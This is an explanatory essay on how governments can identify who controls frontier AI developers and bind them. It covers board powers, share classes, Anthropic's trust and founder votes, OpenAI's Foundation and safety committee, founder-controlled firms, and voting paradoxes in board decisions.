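# How governments can identify and bind the boards that control frontier AI developers

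## What a board is and what a government needs to know about it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. At each company, a few people decide when to start a training run (the long computation that produces a new model), whether to release the result, and what to do if a released model causes harm. Legally, those decisions belong first to the board, the directors who govern the company and who appoint and dismiss its chief executive. A government that wants a say in these decisions has to deal with company law before AI policy, because company law determines who can make commitments on the company's behalf and whose complaints a court will hear.

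### From owners to officers

Ordinarily, shareholders own the company and elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive and other officers, and the officers run the business. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*), so the usual starting point is the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. This law places the "business and affairs" of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's founding document provides otherwise. Every other state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook.

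Shareholders have no right to manage the business themselves. A shareholder who thinks a model is too dangerous to release cannot order the company to hold it back, and can only vote for other directors and hope that enough other shareholders do the same. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, but some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent. The textbook chapter *Functions And Powers Of Directors* explains that changes to the founding document need their consent too.

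None of these rules refers to AI models. A training run is a business decision, like opening a factory, so the board is responsible for it but may delegate it to the officers. The table shows the likely division of authority under the general rules, though any company can change much of it.

| Decision | Shareholders | Board | Chief executive and other officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | No direct say | Approves the plan and the largest commitments | Draft the plan and spend the money |
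| Training runs | No direct say | Considers the largest, as spending or strategy | Choose, schedule and halt them |
| Release of a model | No direct say | Can reserve the decision for itself or a committee | Decide in the ordinary case |
| Response to an incident | No direct say | Oversees, and can order a halt | Act first and report upwards |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | Can replace the directors | Decides | No formal say |
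| Change to the founding document | Must approve | Proposes | Prepare the text |

Boards often work through committees, and committees with the same name can have very different powers. The Delaware Code allows a committee of directors to exercise nearly all the powers of the full board, but only to the extent that the board's resolution or the company's bylaws (its internal rules) provide. A safety committee, a group of directors who oversee the risks of a company's models, might therefore have stop authority (the power to halt training, deployment or release) or might only be able to give advice. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the two directors who sit on it. Whether that committee has stop authority or can only advise depends on the wording of the documents that created it.

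Directors also depend on the officers for most of what they know. The Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's staff. The State of Delaware adds that directors should read such reports critically, but few directors could check a technical safety evaluation themselves. Directors have the legal power to stop a release, but they may learn of a reason to do so only if the people who want the release tell them.

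### Charters, share classes and duties

A company's founding document is its charter, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware. It fixes the company's purpose, share classes and voting rules. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it amended its charter to create a new kind of share for the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can now elect and remove a majority of its board.

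A share class is a set of shares that carry the same rights. Classes with different voting rights let a company sell ownership without selling control. SpaceX, the rocket company that bought xAI in February 2026, has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

A controlling holder is a person or body whose votes can elect or remove most of the board, or decide general shareholder votes, whatever share of the company it owns. Elon Musk is the controlling holder of SpaceX. A government could also borrow the definition that the Delaware Code uses for lawsuits over conflicts of interest. Under that definition, a holder qualifies if it has a majority of the votes in the election of directors, or the right to fill a majority of the board's seats with its own nominees. A third of the votes can also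 be enough if the holder has managerial authority too, and the two together give it the same power as a majority. None of these tests depends on how much of the company's profit the holder would receive. A company can also have two controlling holders. At Anthropic, the founders have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and the trust chooses most of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

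Fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company or charity they serve. A director breaches it by steering a contract to a family firm on unfair terms, but almost certainly not by approving a risky product in good faith after reading the relevant papers. Under the "business judgment rule", Delaware courts decline to second-guess an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. Courts act on carelessness only when it amounts to gross negligence, and even then the charter may shield directors from paying damages. A shareholder who considered a model release reckless would therefore have a poor case. The duty is much stricter about breaking the law. Directors may not cause a company to violate the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it has policies for complying with the regulations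 that apply to it.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic is one, and its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to people on account of their interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. Those shareholders must hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports for Anthropic's planned share offering, 2% would be $30 billion, so listing would lower the threshold to $2 million and allow many more investors to sue. The company must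 report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery became the first court to rule on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026). Shareholders had challenged a financing that would raise two existing investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price. The court held that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, who have other interests to balance. It then dismissed the case under a statutory safe harbour, which protects a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it.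 Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as giving boards significant protection and flexibility.

That flexibility means the benefit corporation form permits caution but does little to require it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein had already argued that a benefit corporation can treat the public as a pretext while it pursues profit, and nothing in the ruling would stop it. But a board that gave up a lot of money to delay a dangerous model could use the same rule as a defence if its investors sued. The ruling was a single trial-level decision about the price of a financing, and no court has yet applied the safe harbour to a decision about AI safety.

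The last of the basic forms is the nonprofit parent, a charity that controls a for-profit company. OpenAI had this structure when its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The charity's board usually chooses its own successors, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that it has no shareholders who could vote it out or sue it. This frees the board from pressure by investors who want faster returns, but it also means that few people can correct the board if it strays from its mission.

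### Why the word "board" can mislead

The law lets a company place control outside its board, although the discussion so far has assumed that the board holds it. A Delaware charter can assign the board's powers to someone else. It can give some directors more votes than others, so a majority of directors may not have a majority of the votes. It can also let one class of shares elect certain directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause.

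Elon Musk, the founder, holds the power at SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reported from the company's filing that only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and Musk controls the Class B votes. The directors therefore lack a board's usual power to dismiss the chief executive. SpaceX is now xAI's parent company, so an official who negotiated only with xAI's management would be dealing with people SpaceX can overrule.

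At Anthropic, an official would have to look above the board to the trust. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the company's prospectus that lets the trust dismiss the chief executive directly. The trust would have to change the directors and leave the dismissal to them. That would take time, which could matter in an emergency.

Some bodies with "board" in their names do not govern a company. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram but does not appoint Meta's management.

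### Three things to establish

A government that wants to bind a frontier developer needs to find out who can make the developer's decisions, what those people have promised and to whom, and what would change their decisions.

A government can find out who can decide by asking who could remove each person in the chain of authority, until the answer is nobody or the same person again. At SpaceX the search ends with Musk, and under a self-perpetuating charity it ends with the charity's board. The relevant documents are the charter, the bylaws, any shareholder agreements and the resolutions that set up committees. Who can decide also depends on the decision. The person who could halt a training run immediately is probably an officer not named in these documents. Someone with the power to dismiss that officer's boss may have no direct experience of training runs.

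Developers make many promises to investors in prospectuses, to customers in contracts, and to the public in safety policies. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. If a company announces that it will pause training when a model reaches some level of danger, and later withdraws the announcement, nobody can make it pause. A regulator might punish the announcement as deceptive if it was false when the company made it, but the penalty would not force the company to pause. A binding commitment is one that somebody outside the company can enforce. For example, a customer can enforce a contract, and a regulator can enforce a statute or a consent order, which is a settlement that imposes continuing duties on a company, with penalties for breach.

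Whoever can enforce a promise can generally also choose not to. A customer may waive a safety clause in return for a lower price. Shareholders can enforce the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, but they may see no reason to sue over a risk that falls mostly on other people. A government that relies on either commitment therefore depends on the customer or the shareholders choosing to enforce it. Directors must also try in good faith to see that the company complies with its legal duties, an obligation they don't have for a promise made only in a press release.

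The hardest of the three to learn is what would change a decision, because much of the answer is in no legal document. A party has leverage if it can credibly do or withhold something that changes another's decision. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and no duty to raise profits. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days after they dismissed him, following pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the company's own staff. Neither the investors nor the staff had a vote on the board, so anyone who had read only the charter would have predicted the wrong outcome. Suppliers can also have leverage. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) lists a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, which makes one frontier developer dependent on the owner of another.

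### Four views on binding boards

People who agree on all this still disagree about what a government should do. Some think boards should bind themselves through charters, trusts and published safety policies, because boards understand the technology and can act sooner than a legislature. Others would leave decisions with the board but require it by law to disclose them and to admit outside auditors. Supporters of licensing want a developer, and perhaps each of its directors, to hold a permission that the state can withdraw. Still others think governments should offer developers things they want in return for enforceable terms, such as a golden share, which gives a government a veto over named decisions without ordinary ownership.

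A single proposal can combine these views. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, for instance, would offer lighter regulation to companies with stronger internal governance and would consider putting one or a few government appointees on their boards.

How sound each view is depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether boards keep their commitments when doing so is expensive. If they don't, self-government fails. The second is whether governments can learn enough about what happens inside a developer to enforce anything. Audit, licensing and any bargain whose terms somebody has to check all depend on this. The third is who has leverage over whom when the state wants the technology and the developer wants the state's money, electricity and permission.

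## Who holds the votes at each frontier developer

Anthropic's structure is a good one to trace first because the company had to describe its voting rules in a prospectus before it could sell shares to the public. It filed the first version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Its Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the sale had closed.

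Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only one is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table follows Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last amendment before the sale. The count of board seats comes from *Anthropic After the IPO* by Zinner (2026), who read the final prospectus.

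| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders personally | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
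| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote covers whatever the company puts to all its shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

### The founders' 50.1%

A pension fund that bought 20% of Anthropic's Class A shares would hold just under 10% of the general vote, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. Founder LLC would hold the other 50.1% through its single Class F share, so it could outvote the fund and every other Class A holder combined.

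Waiting for the founders' votes to be diluted wouldn't help the fund either. The Class F share's voting weight adjusts so that it always equals 50.1% of the general vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The public offering grew from 825 million shares to 1.127 billion between the amendment of 17 November and the closing three days later, but the founders' percentage did not change.

Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses that 50.1%, as Financial Express reports, and Libnanews describes the same rule in the final prospectus. The seven members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. A majority usually decides, so any four members can direct the Class F vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Some decisions need a higher threshold.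 Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in the vote.

An official who persuaded Dario Amodei, Anthropic's public face, would still need three other founders to agree with him before the Class F share could be voted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. The contrast is fair as a description of the rules, but in practice the seven founders have stayed united since they left OpenAI together in 2020.

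If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes in proportion, subject to a quorum. This is the one ordinary circumstance in which outside investors could decide a general vote. Seven founders can't tie unless someone abstains, but six can. If one founder has left, the other six split three to three, and Class A holders vote 70 to 30 for a proposal, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30 and the proposal passes by that margin. The pension fund's 20% of Class A would then count for about 20% of the whole vote instead of 10%.

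The founders also own Class A shares, which each may vote as they please. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million for each founder at the end of September, including certain stock options. The seven holdings total about 1.7 billion shares, more than the 1.127 billion sold in the public offering. So when the founders agree, they hold more than 50.1% of the vote. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion, although the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times.

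Amazon and Google, Anthropic's biggest outside owners, hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote, so they have less voting power than a retail investor with one Class A share. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the outstanding stock after the offering and Google's at 13.4%, before a slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC's investment arm bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the listing. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer could vote shares that Google could not. The arrangement prevents Google and Microsoft, which build competing models, from voting in Anthropic's elections. Suppliers also have contractual rights that do not appear in the share register.

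### The trust's majority on the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which gives it no vote on general matters but lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding this power to the founders' 50.1% as if both were percentages of one vote. They apply in separate elections, with the Trust choosing four directors and the founders' majority choosing the other three.

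The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on that committee, but KSL explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules and so exempts it. The advance notice gives management time to object to a new trustee, but not the power to veto one.

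Trustees have sometimes had to choose between this role and public policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and one of the original trustees, stepped down in 2024 to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. A government that recruits a trustee for their expertise may deprive the trust of it.

According to Popular AI, the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and change who sits on the board, but they could not themselves halt a model release or dismiss the chief executive.

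Two details weaken the majority that four of seven seats gives Anthropic's trust. Zinner notes that one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If the approval has to come from someone outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own. A majority of authorised seats also means little if one is empty. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. By late September one of the seven seats was vacant, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

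The vacant seat was one of the trust's. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the charter as it stood on 7 October, before the listing. The trust had elected three directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The other three were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. Under that charter the chief executive broke ties, so for a time Dario Amodei could have settled a deadlock between the trust's directors and the rest of the board, possibly including one about his own company's safety decisions.

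The trustees could have ended this by filling their seat. An official who relies on the trust should still count the directors in office before any important vote, and check whether the charter adopted at the listing kept the tie-break.

### How the trust can be overruled

It is harder to tell whether anyone can take away the trust's powers. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that, as a failsafe, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to loops, the charter of early October had no such provision. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. From this, loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

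Since Anthropic's listing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing. The employees' Class E stock carries votes only on limited matters, and those votes seem to be the main reason it exists. Before the filing, Business Standard had described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

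Anthropic's trust is well protected against outside investors, who cannot disable it even if they all agree. It has some protection against the founders, who would need the staff's support, but little against the founders and staff acting together. Whether that is a weakness depends on how the staff would act. They may care more about safety than any investor would, and could resist an attempt to disable the trust in order to rush out a dangerous model. But the founders run the company that employs them, and a dispute over a release would probably come when a rival was ahead and everyone's shares were at stake. An independent regulator would not accept a company's staff as the only outside check on its owners, and a government has little reason to do so here.

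Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks to him like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields of expertise that trustees are meant to have, but the three directors whom loops names come from streaming, government and pharmaceuticals. They may be excellent at supervising a large company. None of them is known for technical work on AI, so they would have to rely on the staff or outside experts to judge, for example, whether an evaluation missed a dangerous capability.

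KSL reports that if Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak because, under current Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over those provisions.

The two special shares also limit each other. A change to the charter needs approval from both the board, most of which the trust elects, and the general vote, which the founders decide. A government that wanted to write stop authority for a safety committee into the charter would therefore need the support of a majority of directors and at least four founders. Once both sides had agreed, neither could easily undo the change alone, so a promise in the charter would be much harder to reverse than a policy on the company's website.

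### When the founders leave

The founders' control will eventually end, though perhaps not for decades. The company takes back the Class F share without paying for it if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days and a further 450 days then pass, about a year and a half in total. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. Business Standard reported earlier that three of the seven would have to keep a minimum number of shares, so a founder who sells their shares may count as having left.

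The founders' control becomes more concentrated as their number falls, until it ends. A majority is four people when there are seven founders, three when there are five, and two when there are three. At that point, two people could cast 50.1% of the general vote, except on decisions that need a higher threshold. Anyone assessing the structure should consider which two founders might end up with that majority, as well as the seven who hold control today.

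After the Class F share has gone, the Class A holders will decide general votes and elect the three directors outside the trust's control. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so an investor who wins one election will replace only some of the directors. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow down hostile takeovers. The trust will keep its Class T share unless someone has amended it by then, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point on, which would in effect move control from the founders to the trust.

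### The safety and risk committee

The trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is a founder or an employee, so the committee is more independent of management than the nominating committee is.

It is still unconfirmed whether the committee can halt a release by itself. If its two directors can only advise, they would need two more votes for a majority of the full seven-member board. Hastings and the fourth trust-elected director could provide those votes, so the four trust-elected directors could stop a release whatever the committee's formal powers, as long as all four seats are filled and all four directors agree.

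Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose, NDTV Profit reports. A shareholder who bought after reading that will find it harder to claim that a halted release surprised them.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI reaches a similar result to Anthropic, but with a charity instead of a trust. The business has been a Delaware public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, since a restructuring in October 2025 that followed an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit that already controlled the business is now called the OpenAI Foundation. At the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Later share sales will have changed these figures.

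Shareholdings matter little for control of OpenAI. The Foundation has a special right to appoint every member of the company's board and can remove any of them at any time. This right is stronger than that of Anthropic's trust, which covers four of seven seats, and no OpenAI founder holds anything like the Class F share to offset it. On paper, the Foundation's directors are the controlling holder of OpenAI, and Microsoft could not have outvoted them with its 27%.

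When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. A parent board can dismiss a subsidiary's directors if they put revenue ahead of the mission, but with this much overlap, the directors would mostly be policing their own decisions. The settlement with the attorneys general addressed this only modestly, by requiring the Foundation to have at least two directors from outside the company's board within a year. Two independent directors can ask questions and record objections, but they cannot outvote the rest of the board.

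The exception at the start was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and Kolter attends the company's board meetings as an observer. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is the clearest case among the large developers of a committee that can block a release without first winning a vote of the full board.

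The committee's express power to halt covers releases, but a model can cause harm inside a company before its release. The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for test results. The Foundation's board appoints the committee's members, so a majority of directors who disliked a decision could in time replace them. A government that wanted to rely on the committee would do better to protect its members from removal than to expand its formal powers.

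OpenAI's directors are also instructed to consider the company's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. An ordinary public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, asks its directors to balance the two. A director who voted to release a risky model because a delay would cost too much would breach OpenAI's instruction, but someone would have to prove the motive.

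OpenAI has not yet made the disclosures that come with a stock market listing. It postponed its share offering until 2027, and Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Software Claude* (2026) reports that the company cited growing doubts about the safety of AI models as one reason. Until it lists, outsiders will know less about its shareholders' rights than about those of Anthropic's shareholders.

### Companies with a founder in control

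Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX use an older arrangement in which one class of stock has ten votes per share and another has one. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of the shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder has a majority when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, so any stake above one eleventh, or about 9.1%, is enough to control the company.

Founders with this kind of stock must keep a real stake in the company to stay in control. Anthropic's Class F share has no economic value, and its 50.1% does not shrink as the founders sell their other shares, until too few of them meet the minimum holding. For a government, the difference is that founder control at Anthropic would end all at once, rather than declining gradually as it does at the older companies when founders sell or give away stock.

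Alphabet owns Google and Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. It is a Delaware corporation with three classes of stock, one of which has no votes. In 2025 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held a little over half of the votes and a far smaller share of the stock, though neither had a majority alone. Both were directors, but Sundar Pichai managed the company. Google DeepMind is a division and has no board elected by outside shareholders. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's management, and his promises bind the company only as far as Pichai and the directors allow.

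To settle a shareholder lawsuit about its antitrust troubles, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to set up a separate board committee for risk and compliance. The committee is general rather than specific to AI safety, but the case shows that shareholders without control can change a board's structure by suing when they could never win the change in a vote.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and chairman of Meta, held about 61% of the votes in 2025, when it was a Delaware corporation, with less than 15% of the shares. Meta's directors can legally dismiss him, but he can replace them at the next election or sooner, so a dismissal would last only if he accepted it. Despite his control, the US government has already required a committee on Meta's board, through a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that made the company create one on privacy. The committee deals with personal data and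 has no known authority over the release of AI models.

Other shareholders have tried to influence Meta on safety and failed. The Straits Times reports that activists spent years raising child protection at annual meetings while the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. The activists could never have won a vote that Zuckerberg opposed, and Meta agreed to pay only because of legal claims. Such claims usually succeed only after the harm has happened, so they are a poor way to control a technology whose worst risks may be irreversible.

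SpaceX, xAI's parent, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law binds Musk as its controlling shareholder, and the Delaware cases on directors' duties don't apply directly. Musk is also chief executive, so his votes protect his own decisions. xAI itself began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but dropped that status in 2024, well before the merger. Governments can't rely on a public benefit form to bind a company when its owners can drop it so easily. Neither company is known to have a safety committee with stop authority.

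### Microsoft

Microsoft, the simplest case, is a Washington State corporation with one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which each hold less than 10% on behalf of millions of savers. Satya Nadella is both chairman and chief executive, but the directors could dismiss him, and he would not have enough votes to reverse the decision. The board committee that handles environmental, social and public policy matters also oversees responsible AI, but it would need the full board's backing to stop a product.

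Microsoft's board is a board in the usual company-law sense. A government could negotiate with its directors and expect the agreement to hold, at least until investors grew unhappy enough to elect others. Those investors care mostly about returns, and the directors would have to explain to them every year why they had given up profit for safety. Zuckerberg could make the same choice at Meta without answering to anyone.

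### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, the leading French developer, is privately held. Its legal form, the *société par actions simplifiée*, requires a president but no board of directors, and lets the shareholders write most of the governance rules. Arthur Mensch, one of its three founders, is the chief executive. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11% of Mistral in September 2025 and received a seat on its strategic committee. The committee's powers are set by the company's statutes and its shareholders' agreement, and the agreement is not public.

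Press reports in early 2025, drawing on Chinese company records, put Liang Wenfeng's stake in DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer he founded, at more than 80%, mostly held through companies linked to his hedge fund. With a stake that large, committees and share classes matter little. An agreement with DeepSeek is in effect an agreement with Liang, and it would hold only as long as the Chinese state permitted it.

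Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a Cayman Islands company with a structure similar to the one described in Anthropic's prospectus. A partnership of senior managers may nominate a simple majority of Alibaba's directors, regardless of how many shares the partners own. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who are meant to be outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, the partners are insiders with money in Alibaba.

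Voting power is also a less complete guide to who controls a developer in China. In 2021 a state-linked investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its directors. Providers of public chatbots must also register their models with the authorities, and a regulator can hold back a release without owning any shares. An outsider who wants a Chinese developer to stop something may therefore need to persuade officials before directors.

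### Who can dismiss and who can stop

The entries for companies other than Anthropic are mostly based on their structures in 2025, and a government should check them against the latest filings. Officers at every company listed can halt a release in the ordinary course of business, so the third column lists the people who could order a halt over the officers' objections.

| Developer | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release | What is not public |
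|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, four of whose seven members the trust elects | A majority of the board; the safety committee's own authority is unconfirmed | The trust agreement, as of early October 2026 |
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | The Safety and Security Committee, or the company's board | The committee's deliberations and the full list of shareholders |
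| Alphabet | The board, which Page and Brin can together replace | The board | Records of internal release reviews |
| Meta | The board in law; in practice only with Zuckerberg's consent | Zuckerberg; the board in law | Whether the board has reserved any release decisions for itself |
| Microsoft | The board | The board | The full terms of its contracts with OpenAI |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, through his Class B votes | Musk | What xAI's managers may decide without him |
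| Mistral | Whoever its statutes and shareholders' agreement empower | The president, or a body the statutes name | The shareholders' agreement |
| DeepSeek | Liang | Liang, or the Chinese authorities | Nearly all of its internal rules |

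## How a company differs from a state as a party to an agreement

A government that signs an agreement with another country or a company relies on a group of people to act later as the group has promised. Governments have long practice in making such agreements with each other, and a frontier developer resembles a small foreign power in some ways. It has a leader, interests and secrets of its own, and, like a state, it can make decisions that outlast the people who made them. But agreements with companies differ from agreements with states in what happens when one side stops keeping its word.

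### How a board makes up its mind

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can make decisions or only the people in it can. Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can, because it has an internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of offices with their powers, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's own. If the directors vote at a properly called meeting to delete a dangerous model, for reasons that fit the company's policies, French would call the deletion the company's act and hold the company responsible. The deletion would be an engineer's own act if the engineer did it on a whim.

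A promise made in the proper form by someone with the authority to make it still binds a company after that person leaves. But a company's formal structure can be a poor guide to how people in it actually make decisions. For example, OpenAI's investors and staff had no formal role in choosing its chief executive when they pressed the board to take Sam Altman back.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use a different test. An agent must have goals and beliefs about the world, and act on both with reasonable consistency. They argue that some groups pass this test, and that knowing the members' views is not enough to know the views of such a group. Much of their case rests on a voting problem called the discursive dilemma.

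Suppose a developer's policy allows a release only if the safety tests were thorough and the safeguards work. Three directors have to decide.

| | Were the tests thorough? | Do the safeguards work? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict one another. Most directors think the tests were thorough and most think the safeguards work, which is enough for a release under the policy, yet most vote against releasing. If the chair calls a single vote on the release, the company holds the model back. If the chair calls separate votes on the tests and the safeguards, then applies the policy to the results, the company releases the model against the judgment of two of its three directors.

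*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives the example of three judges who must order a retrial if either the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the appellant's confession was forced. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although no majority finds either fault.

Many safety policies could require a pause if any one of several dangers is present. If seven directors each see a different one of seven listed dangers, they all think the company should pause, but if the board votes on each danger separately, every vote fails six to one. A government negotiating a pause clause should therefore ask for a single vote on whether any of the dangers is present.

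The contradiction is not necessarily rare. Suppose each director in the release example is equally likely to hold any of the four pairs of views about the tests and the safeguards, independently of the others. A board of three would then contradict itself about 9% of the time (6 cases out of 64), and a board of seven about 18% of the time. Real directors read the same papers and talk to each other, so the true rate is probably lower.

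An official who interviewed all three directors about the tests and the safeguards would predict a release and could easily be wrong. The official also needs to know the exact question the board will vote on and who drafts it. Even that may not be enough, because directors can vote tactically. If the chair calls separate votes on the tests and the safeguards, Director B can stop the release by voting that the tests were not thorough, although she believes they were. Tying an agreement to a recorded resolution on a specified question is safer than tying it to what the directors are thought to believe.

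List and Pettit conclude that some groups are agents in their own right, because two boards whose members hold identical views can still reach different positions. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the axioms behind this argument cannot naturally be read as descriptions of how groups behave. Director B's tactical vote also counts against List and Pettit, since nobody could explain the result without knowing her motives. A government can hold the company to its board's resolution, and study the directors to predict the next one, without settling this dispute.

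Cabinets and legislatures can fall into the same contradiction, so none of this distinguishes a company from a state. The two differ first in where they get their authority and who can make them carry out an agreement.

### What others can do to each

| Point | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A charter issued under some state's law | Its own constitution, and recognition by other states |
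| Who can compel performance | Courts and regulators where it has assets or staff | Its own courts, as far as its law allows; other states mainly by pressure |
| Immunity from suit | Ordinarily none | Broad, unless it consents or an exception applies |
| Replacement of leaders | By directors or a controlling holder, sometimes overnight | By election, succession or revolt |
| Sale or merger | Common | Very rare |
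| Change of legal home | Possible, usually with shareholders' consent | Impossible |
| Insolvency | A court can reorganise or liquidate it, and shareholders lose only what they invested | It can default, but no court can wind it up |
| Leaders' duties | To the company and its shareholders, sometimes balanced against a public purpose | To citizens, who enforce them mostly through politics |

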